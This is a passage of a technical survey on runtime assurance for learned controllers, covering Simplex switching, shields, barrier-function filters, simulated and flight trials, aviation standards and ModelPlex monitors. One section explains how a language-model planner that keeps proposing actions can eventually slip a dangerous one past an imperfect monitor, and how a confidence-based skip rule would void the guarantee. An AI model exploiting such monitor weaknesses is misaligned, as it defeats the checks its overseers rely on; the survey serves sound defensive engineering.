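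A monitor that used the 25-metre rule would leave the controller in charge of a car 26 metres from the obstacle. If the controller accelerated, by the next check the car would be 23.985 metres away and travelling at 20.3 metres per second. The fallback would then brake fully, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 5.3 metres per second.

For a speed v, a checking interval T, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the fallback must take over when the distance is less than

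vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b).

Checking a hundred times a second would lower the limit in the example to 25.28 metres, while checking once a second would raise it to 54.56 metres. The formula must also include any other delay. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the car holds its speed in the meantime, the limit rises by about 4 metres. Adhikary and Dey (2026) object in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

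The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. Smolka and Stoller, in their work on a version of Simplex for neural networks, note that the fallback stays in control after a switch in the traditional design. But the proof allows the controller to return as soon as the test succeeds again, which can happen very quickly. Suppose the fallback takes over at 27.7 metres. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is 25.74 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 19.2 metres per second. The limit for that speed is 25.70 metres, so the controller could already take over again. This would be safe, but the car might switch between braking and accelerating several times a second. Requiring some extra distance before the controller returns would prevent that.

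### Shields as games

Simplex replaces the whole controller when a single command would be dangerous, whereas a shield blocks only the dangerous actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. A shield requires a model with a finite number of states, in which the controller picks an action and its surroundings then respond in the worst way the model allows, turn after turn.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, explains the method with a delivery drone on a grid, where the wind can push the drone off course. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, and the wind can push it into the building either way. It has not crashed yet, but it has no safe action left. An algorithm finds all such states by working backwards:

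1. Mark every state in which the system has already failed.
2. Mark every state in which each available action allows a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. From each of them, at least one action leads to another unmarked state whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in this region, so the system never fails. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

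A car on a strip of cells shows how the marks spread. At each step the car keeps its speed or changes it by one, up to a maximum of 3, then moves forward that number of cells. It crashes if too few cells ahead are free. The first pass marks speed 2 with no free cells, because the car can slow only to 1 and would still need a free cell. It also marks speed 3 with one free cell or none. The second pass marks speed 3 with two free cells, because slowing to 2 leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells, which is already marked. The third pass adds no marks.

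Suppose the car has speed 2 and five free cells. Speeding up to 3 would leave two free cells at speed 3, so the shield blocks it two steps before the crash would happen. Keeping the speed at 2 would leave three free cells, so the shield allows it.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the controller's choice. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the controller choose any action and replaces unsafe choices. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing system. Either type can also protect a system during training. When a post-shield replaces an action during training, the learning algorithm should credit the reward to the action the system executed, because crediting the proposed action would teach the network to associate an unsafe action with the reward for a safe one.

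The finite model is the main limitation, because most machines have continuous positions and speeds. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) instead write the requirement as a logical formula over real numbers. With many earlier shields, the system could reach a state where no action satisfied all the requirements, for example when avoiding one obstacle meant hitting another. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that a permitted action exists for every possible observation, a condition called *realizability*. If the controller proposes a forbidden action, their shield returns the nearest permitted one.

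Realizability doesn't guarantee that the formula expresses what the engineers meant. Kim and colleagues introduce their notation with the example of a robot that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Their formula forbids steps of more than 1 to the left when the robot's position is less than 1, so a robot at 0.5 may still move 0.9 to the left and end up at −0.4. They call the example highly simplified, but a shield that enforced this formula perfectly would still let the robot go below zero.

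### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A *barrier-function filter* can adjust a controller's command by varying amounts. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes how the filter receives the command and passes it on unaltered unless safety requires a change. When a change is needed, the filter sends the closest command that keeps a barrier function within its limits.

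The barrier certificate for the braking car, B = v²/14 − d, also works with the brakes in this example. B is negative while the car can still stop by braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the fallback can brake at 8. The filter limits how fast B may rise towards zero. A common choice is

rate of change of B ≤ −αB,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. With α = 1 per second, B may rise by at most 10 per second when it is −10 and by at most 1 per second when it is −1. It can never cross zero.

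If u is the car's acceleration, B changes at the rate v(1 + u/7). At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the obstacle, B is −11.43, and the condition becomes

20(1 + u/7) ≤ 11.43,

so u can be at most −3. If the network asks to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the filter brakes at 3 instead. At 60 metres, the condition allows accelerations of up to 4, which is more than the car can manage, so every command passes unchanged. Braking at 7 always satisfies the condition as long as B is not positive, so the filter can always find a permitted command.

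The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 40 metres, a filter with α = 2 would let the network accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, but it would have to brake harder later. Simplex would also not intervene at 40 metres, but it would apply full braking below 27.77 metres.

When there is only one command to choose, the filter compares two numbers. A drone with four rotors has four commands, so the filter has to find the permitted combination closest to the one requested. For many machines, the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, so this is a small, standard optimisation problem that the filter solves at every control step. The calculation guarantees the condition only at that instant, so a filter that holds its command constant for 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin, as the switching rule did.

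### Model, interference and computing cost

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, treats switching and filtering as two ways of intervening to keep a system safe, with the safety mechanism designed separately from the main controller. Shields have the same goal, and the three methods differ mainly in which part of the process requires the most work.

| | Simplex | Shield | Barrier-function filter |
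|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | A proof for the fallback, and bounds on the motion over one period | A finite model of everything relevant to safety, or a logical formula | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function |
| Interference | Replaces the controller completely | Blocks unsafe actions and allows all others | Makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition |
| Work before deployment | Designing and verifying the fallback | Solving the game over all states | Finding and verifying the barrier function |
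| Work while running | One short prediction per check | Usually looking up the permitted actions | One small optimisation per control step |

Simplex requires the least knowledge, because the monitor only needs to predict one period ahead and the fallback can be crude, but its interventions are also the crudest. A shield interferes less, but its model can become enormous. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion states. According to the survey article on shields, some methods handle billions of states, partly by leaving out features that don't affect safety, but real applications may need far more. Filters avoid this growth but depend on a suitable barrier function, which is hard to find for complicated machines.

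"Least interference" also means different things in the last two columns. A shield does not intervene until a guarantee is about to become impossible to keep. A filter makes the smallest change to the current command, but its condition may start to apply long before any real danger, as it did at 40 metres.

### When some risk is unavoidable

An ordinary shield assumes the worst case at every step. If a sensor can fail, the shield must assume that it will, which may leave no safe action. *Probabilistic shields* accept a small risk instead. In the version favored in the survey article, the shield allows an action if the system, by acting as safely as possible afterward, could still keep the probability of failure below a limit for a set number of steps.

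That proviso is a weakness. Suppose one action carries a 10% risk of a crash, another carries none, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could take the safe action at every later step. It allows the risky action again at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a 34% chance of crashing.

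An ordinary shield always keeps the system safe and never interferes with a controller that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can do both.

The proof uses a coin toss. Heads leads to one room and tails to another, and each room has a safe button and a fatal one. The probability of death must not exceed 50%. A controller that presses the fatal button only after heads meets this limit, and so does one that presses it only after tails, so the shield must not interfere with either. In either room, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in the other, so it must allow the fatal button in both. A controller that always presses the fatal button then dies with probability 1, which is above the limit.

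Some compromise is necessary, and Heck and colleagues describe several. An *optimistic* shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it can let an unsafe one exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield always keeps to the limit by assuming the worst about everything that didn't happen, and in their experiments it blocked as much as an ordinary shield. A *saturated* shield makes an arbitrary choice, such as allowing the fatal button after heads and never after tails. It keeps to the limit, but it can't allow any more controllers without exceeding that limit.

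To build shields that approach saturation, Heck and colleagues start with a strict shield and use recorded runs to add permissions, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. They update the shield only between runs, because adding permissions during a run could permit the fatal button after heads in one run and after tails in another, each time on the assumption that the other room was safe.

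### Making sure that something good happens

A shield can keep a drone safe by never letting it take off. To enforce liveness as well, the shield must ensure that the drone eventually reaches its destination. One approach is to block only the actions that would make the destination unreachable, such as flying on until too little battery remains to get there. This is enough to ensure arrival if the drone sooner or later tries every permitted action. Otherwise the shield must eventually force an action, and it is hard to decide when, because the drone might have reached the destination by itself a moment later.

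*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that gradually raises the probability of a required action, for controllers that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its charger, but at the junction that leads there its network takes the correct turn only 2% of the time. The shield counts the visits to the junction since the robot last took that turn, multiplies the count by a number γ, adds the result to the turn's probability, and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, five missed turns raise the probability from 2% to about 35%, and fifty raise it to 84%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, so the turn eventually becomes the only option left.

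Anand and colleagues proved that the shielded system satisfies every specification in a broad class that includes safety and liveness, as long as it starts in a state from which the specification can be satisfied. The shield requires information about which moves are possible but not how likely they are. Engineers can choose a small γ to make the shield interfere less or a large γ to get results sooner. The liveness guarantee has no deadline, so a robot whose battery lasts an hour needs a separate rule requiring it to finish within that time.

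*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that leaves the goal achievable without forcing the agent towards it. The paper mainly addresses what happens when an assumption about the surroundings turns out to be false. In one example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield has no valid action.

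Their system detects the violation, pauses the agent and has a program repair the specification. The program first looks for a weaker assumption that fits what happened. If no shield exists under that assumption, it weakens the requirements too. The new shield is correct for the repaired specification, but in the mine that specification has to allow either flooding or running the pump in methane. Georgescu and colleagues stress that people can read the repair and see what changed. Even so, most mine operators would presumably want to decide in advance which requirement to weaken.

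### Controllers that keep proposing

Simplex was designed for a controller that issues one command at a time, but a planner based on a language model may keep proposing actions until one is accepted. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows that this retrying can invalidate a guarantee that appears sound.

Suppose a monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. If ten proposals are all dangerous and the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor accepts at least one is

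1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of error on each proposal and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 92% after fifty proposals. The planner doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, because repeated proposals are enough. If the monitor errs on either every proposal or none, the probability stays at 5%. If no two errors can occur together, it reaches 50% after ten proposals.

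The remedy is to make the guarantee cover the whole set of permitted actions. Before it receives any proposal, the monitor computes the set of actions it will accept. The relevant error is the probability that this set contains any action that is not *viable*, meaning one that would break the safety requirement or leave the fallback unable to recover. If this probability is 5%, the planner can make a thousand proposals in that step and the risk of executing a non-viable action is still at most 5%.

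Wan and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and necessary for the limit to hold for every possible planner. It is sufficient because only proposals in the set can be executed. It is necessary because, if the set contains a non-viable action, some planner could pick it. The condition is necessary only for limiting the risk of executing a non-viable action, not for safety as a whole, because an action without a guarantee of recovery may still turn out well.

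If the condition holds, engineers can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument, which is the main attraction of runtime assurance for systems that change every few months. The monitor must control the only route to the motors, and the planner must not be able to make it skip a check. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence would void the guarantee, because the planner could report high confidence every time.

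The bound on the total risk adds up the risks of the separate checks, so ten checks a second with a risk of 0.1% each give an upper bound of 60% for a single minute. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that only the monitor's estimate of the machine's state should be probabilistic. The monitor keeps a region that contains the true state throughout the run with high probability, say 99%. It then computes, with no further statistics, which actions are viable for every state in that region. If the car's monitor estimates that the obstacle is between 30 and 34 metres away, for example, it has to assume it is 30 metres away. The probability of a violation over the whole run is then at most 1% plus any risk remaining from the design of the fallback.

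The region must cover the whole state at once. If a machine has 13 state variables and the monitor uses a separate 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time when the errors are independent. The region must also be valid whichever planner is running. Sensor error estimates made under the old planner may not hold under a new one, so retraining the planner may require measuring the errors again.

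### What poor sensors cost

No monitor can make up for sensors that fail to distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues express this limit as an inequality that applies to every possible monitor.

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second in fog, and the obstacle is either 40 or 26 metres away. At 40 metres, the network may safely keep control until the next check. At 26 metres it may not, since the limit is 27.77. Let r be the probability that the monitor wrongly leaves the network in control at 26 metres, and let w be the probability that it needlessly intervenes at 40. Let δ measure how well the sensors can tell the two cases apart, from 0 if the readings have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Then

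r + w + δ ≥ 1.

The proof is short. At 26 metres, the monitor leaves the network in control with probability r. At 40 metres the readings are different, but by the definition of δ the difference can raise the probability of any decision by at most δ. So at 40 metres the monitor leaves the network in control with probability at most r + δ and intervenes with probability at least 1 − r − δ.

If δ is 0.3 and the engineers accept a risk of 1%, the monitor has to intervene at least 69% of the time when the obstacle is a harmless 40 metres away. Better sensors can lower this minimum, but a better monitor using the same sensors can't. More readings also help if each one carries some information about the distance, but not if the fog makes the two cases look identical.

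The inequality doesn't rule out driving safely in fog. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that one of the two cases can't occur, for instance because the road is closed to anything that could stop on it. The monitor can also hand over to the fallback whenever it can't distinguish the two cases, or restrict the network to actions that are viable in both. Braking hard enough is safe whether the obstacle is 26 or 40 metres away, so the monitor can permit it without determining the distance.

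## Trials of runtime assurance in experiments and in flight

The proofs behind Simplex, shields and filters hold only if their assumptions about the model, the sensors and the timing are correct. Trials test whether those assumptions hold in practice, and how much a guard (the monitor together with its means of correction) slows and interrupts the system. Most trials with learned controllers have taken place in simulation.

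### Shields on small grids

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments in which a delivery drone learns by trial and error on a grid. In one, the drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield is designed on the assumption that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided in five training runs. The unshielded drone took several times as long to learn to earn a similar reward, and collided many times before it did.

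In the other experiment, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The researchers compared shields that limited the risk of a crash in the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, but the zero-risk shield forced the drone to take a long detour around a building, which lowered its final reward. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

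Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests with TempestPy, a toolkit that connects shields to standard learning software. In the first test, agents followed a slippery path beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding sideways. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1% fell into the lava only a few times during training. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in until training ended. In the second test, an opponent patrolled the grid. The agent with a zero-risk shield soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

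These shields remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses, so there are no takeovers to count. The tests also leave out the main practical difficulty, building an accurate model, because Pranger and Könighofer's library of grid games automatically translates each game into a matching model for TempestPy. TempestPy lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

### Learners that depend on the guard

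A learner that trains with a guard may never become safe without it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* with controllers that learned to balance a pendulum. Whenever a controller proposed an *unrecoverable* action, one that could leave the fallback unable to keep the system safe, the guard executed the fallback's action instead, and the controller learned from that action.

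The team tested the trained controllers from 1,000 starting positions, and every run ended with an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Other controllers had learned from the unrecoverable action, which carried a large penalty, while the fallback ended the training run safely. These controllers completed all 1,000 test runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable action. Two learning algorithms gave the same result.

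This complicates the advice to credit the reward to the action the system executed, because the learner then gets no signal that its own proposal was bad. The machine stays safe while the guard is attached, but the guard may have to intervene constantly, and removing it would be dangerous.

Phan and colleagues also retrained neural-network controllers while the guard was operating. Their main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles and must stay at least 0.2 metres from each. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns the rover in a safe direction and drives on. It took over in 456 of 10,000 guarded runs and stayed in control for an average of about 16 seconds in each of those. During that time, a program simulated what the network would have done and retrained the network on the results.

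The team then ran the network without the guard from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less. An unrecoverable action does not always lead to a collision, so the counts of runs with such actions are not collision counts. The obstacles were also in the same places in training and testing.

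The second example is an artificial pancreas, which must keep a simulated diabetic patient's blood glucose from falling below 4 millimoles per litre. No controller can take back insulin it has delivered, so the fallback turns off the pump. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the guard, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network did so in none. But the team had deliberately undertrained the original network, so a better controller would have had less room to improve.

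Researchers disagree about whether to retrain a network on the fallback's actions. Phan and colleagues never did, and warned that a network that learns to imitate the fallback may perform worse. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers to use these actions because doing so requires no simulation and therefore takes less computation. The 2022 paper's network had already finished its initial training, so the pendulum result does not directly contradict this choice.

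### Takeovers that come too late

*SOTER* (2018) describes a programming framework that pairs each untrusted part of a robot's software with a monitor and a fallback. Its developers tested it on a simulated surveillance drone. One monitor and its fallback protected against collisions caused by the autopilot's flight controller, and a second pair landed the drone before its battery ran out. A third checked the routes from a planning program in which the developers had planted bugs.

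The drone flew for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres, with the untrusted software in control more than 96% of the time. The fallbacks averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had signalled the switch to a fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough. Runtime assurance therefore failed in 34 of 143 emergencies, or about a quarter.

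The mathematical proof was sound, but it assumes that the fallback runs at fixed intervals, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. The developers expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

The drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, but it could collide with obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the guard switching between the two controllers.

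A takeover can also come too late because the monitor's model is too simple. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studied a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the controller's command would take the robot, and it switches to a simple path-following program if the robot could not recover from there. This fallback has two settings, one that drives more slowly but can recover from larger errors and one that recovers faster. The team reversed the controller's steering commands to provoke emergencies.

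In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting a single step of 0.05 seconds was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The team then ran tests in a more detailed simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally with the real robot on circular tracks. The table combines the results for different fallback settings and, for the real robot, different curves.

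| Prediction time | Largest deviation, detailed simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Takeovers, real robot | Violations, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The simulator correctly showed that the robot needed a longer prediction, but half a second was enough only in simulation, not on the real robot. All three violations at that setting occurred when the guard could switch between the two versions of the fallback. At 0.75 seconds there were no violations in 70 takeovers, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The team chose the longer predictions by experiment, so the original proof does not cover them. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the proof instead.

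They also guarded a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. In three runs on an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which the team attributed to breaks in the reference path. In the tests on circular tracks, the monitor needed an average of 0.028 milliseconds of computing time per decision and at most 4.13 milliseconds, out of the 50 available.

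### Stopping for harmless obstacles

A guard that intervenes too readily can prevent the machine from doing its job. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Synergistic Simplex*, using a driving network in the CARLA simulator. Their guard uses a laser scanner and a simple geometric algorithm that is certain to detect any stationary obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm classifies as dangerous, the guard brakes the car to a stop.

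The team made the network miss obstacles by replaying driving commands they had recorded on an empty road. They ran each combination of guard and obstacle ten times.

| Guard | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Original guard | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard with lane information | 0 | 0 | 7 |

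The original guard prevented every collision, but it stopped the car for an obstacle that was not in its way. Bansal and colleagues then gave the guard the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The new guard braked for an obstacle in the car's lane but only released the accelerator for one in the next lane. This raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. Those routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a guard.

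When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never completed the route with either guard, because the trial ended once it stopped. In a different simulator, the team instead passed the missed obstacle to the route planner so that the car could steer around it. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner can change course before the car is close enough to the obstacle to trigger emergency braking.

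Noisy estimates also cause false alarms. The delivery robot's monitor estimates the path's curvature from nearby waypoints. Using few waypoints can make noise look like a sharp bend and trigger a takeover, but using many may cause the monitor to miss a real bend. Jäger and colleagues used the larger number on the real robot, but the monitor still triggered at least one needless takeover, after the navigation software recalculated the path.

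### Fallbacks that share a fault with the controller

If the guard uses lane information from the network, the network's mistakes can cause errors in the guard. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit safety functions from relying on unverified machine-learning outputs. They argue for an exception when the output comes from a function independent of the one being guarded. Lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection doesn't depend on it, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, since one fault there could affect both the detector and the guard.

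The exception preserves the original guarantee only when lane detection works. If the network wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the car may release the accelerator when it should brake. Suppose that lane and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, that an unguarded missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and that the lane error misleads the guard half the time. If these effects are independent, the probability of an accident is

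- 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92% with no guard,
- 20% with the original guard, and
- 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 56% with the guard that uses lane information.

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because the original guard never guaranteed safety when lane detection fails. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often the two functions fail together. In their car, a single network computes both from the same camera and laser data, so glare or dirt could plausibly affect both. The trials can't be used to measure how often this happens, because the researchers assumed correct lane detection and working sensors.

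### Repeated switching

To stop control from passing rapidly back and forth, engineers usually set a stricter condition for returning it than for taking it away. At full speed, the rover's guard takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres, and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulated the network's next actions and returned control only if they would not trigger another takeover.

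These margins leave the slower fallback in control for longer. Phan and colleagues found that the exact values made little difference, and Jäger and colleagues saw no systematic effect when they varied a similar margin on their simulated robot. Their guard also prevents the two fallback settings from alternating, because during a recovery it can switch only to the faster setting.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands, with weights that change over time, to avoid abrupt switches. Jäger and colleagues object that blends are hard to prove safe because the two commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the average of their commands may send the vehicle straight into it.

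### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known example of runtime assurance in flight is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014. It protects human pilots who black out or lose track of where the ground is. Its fallback is an automatic manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre only when waiting any longer would leave too little room. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

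The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, for instance, a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn on a training flight in Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a dive.

These rescues are stronger evidence than simulated ones that the approach can work outside the laboratory. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of emergencies in which the system failed. Avoiding the ground is also unusually well suited to runtime assurance, because the ground doesn't move, engineers know in detail how an F-16 flies, and climbing is nearly always safe. A car in traffic has no manoeuvre that is as reliably safe, since even braking can cause a collision from behind.

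In 2023, learned controllers also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the controllers and take over, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controllers, but it does not show whether the pilots could have taken over successfully in an emergency.

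### What aviation certifiers accept

Aviation engineers normally assess how dangerous it would be for each component to fail, and then develop the component with matching care. This process, called *design-time assurance*, is hard to apply to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative for complex functions that have not gone through this process. It describes an architecture for containing such functions and gives requirements for setting the safe boundaries.

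Under ASTM, the guard's own components must still meet design-assurance requirements, so engineers would presumably have to assure the software that failed to run SOTER's fallback in time.

ASTM approved the current edition of the standard in July 2021 to replace the 2017 edition. Its title refers to aircraft systems in general, but Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in a paper written during the revision, gave a title that referred only to unmanned aircraft. The Japanese standards body JSA still includes the 2021 edition in its contents list for ASTM's 2026 volume. The standard gives manufacturers an agreed method, but the aviation authority still decides whether to certify an aircraft that follows it.

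Other texts concern the learned component itself. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Their main document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reports that the seventh draft went out for open consultation. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists two further reports for June 2027, one containing supporting information and the other examining what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in the shield and rover experiments.

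The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

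In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely within its declared operating conditions. This evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, and controls on how developers collect and label data. A manufacturer with a good guard would therefore still have to provide evidence about the learned component.

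The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and components that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the proposal to reinforcement learning and generative AI. For now, it covers the kind of imitation learning used to train the delivery robot's controller, but not the trial-and-error learning used to train the rover's. EASA has begun to address this gap in draft technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

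## Monitors that check the assumptions behind a proof

EASA asks for evidence that a system is safe within its declared operating conditions, but something must also detect when an aircraft has left them. Proofs need a similar check because their guarantees depend on their assumptions. On a wet road, the braking car's barrier certificate is still correct but no longer applies, because the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes. A monitor can compare live measurements with such assumptions and raise an alarm when they don't match. The absence of an alarm is evidence that the proof has applied to this run so far.

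### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model. This is a hybrid-system model, which combines a control program with differential equations for the physics. The paper's running example is a tank that must hold between 0 and m litres of water. The controller measures the contents x and chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds. It may drain up to 1 litre per second or add up to (m − x)/ε. The contents then change at the rate f until the next decision. A theorem prover shows that this tank never overflows.

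A monitor that only compared the contents with m would raise the alarm after the water had spilled. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model could have produced the latest pair of readings, x₀ and x₁, taken t seconds apart. For the tank, this means that

- f was between −1 and (m − x₀)/ε,
- x₁ = x₀ + f·t, and
- neither reading is negative, and t is between 0 and ε.

ModelPlex derives these conditions automatically. It first writes "some run of the model leads from x₀ to x₁" as a logical formula. This formula contains loops and differential equations, so evaluating it on a running machine would take too long. Before deployment, a theorem prover reduces it to plain arithmetic that is equivalent or stricter. A stricter condition can cause false alarms, but any pair of readings that passes is certain to fit the model.

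The method produces three monitors. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller decides once a second.

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. The model allows an inflow of at most 1 litre per second, so the monitor replaces a command of 1.5 with a safe default.
- The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 1 could bring the tank to 10.1 litres, so this monitor accepts at most 0.9.
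- The *model monitor* checks what happened. After one second at 0.5 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.5 litres. If the sensor reads 9.8, a valve may have failed, and the safe default takes over before the tank overflows.

Simplex needs a check like the first one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that ModelPlex also checks the physical part of the model and proves its monitors correct.

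Real sensor readings never match x₀ + f·t exactly, so engineers have to allow some deviation. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how far the machine can depart from the model between readings. Without that limit, Mitsch and Platzer guarantee only that the fallback starts as early as possible. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that cannot measure their whole state.

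A programmer can introduce errors when turning a verified formula into code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) prevented this in *VeriPhy* by using three theorem provers to carry the proof through to the executable program, which they tested on ordinary robot hardware. The physical model may still be inaccurate, so the monitors check it while the robot runs.

Such a check can still come too late. On the wet road, a model monitor would detect that 0.1 seconds of full braking had reduced the car's speed by 0.6 metres per second instead of at least 0.7. But the car might not brake fully until an emergency, when it may already be too close to the obstacle to stop and the fallback can't brake any harder. To detect the problem earlier, the car would need to monitor something like rain or the state of the road surface.

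### Assumptions that the sensors can check

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) includes early warning in its problem definition. Engineers often cannot list everything around a self-driving car, let alone model how those things behave. Seshia proposes analysing the car to find which surroundings it can cope with. Given the system S, a model of its sensors and a specification Φ, an algorithm looks for an assumption Ψ under which S satisfies Φ.

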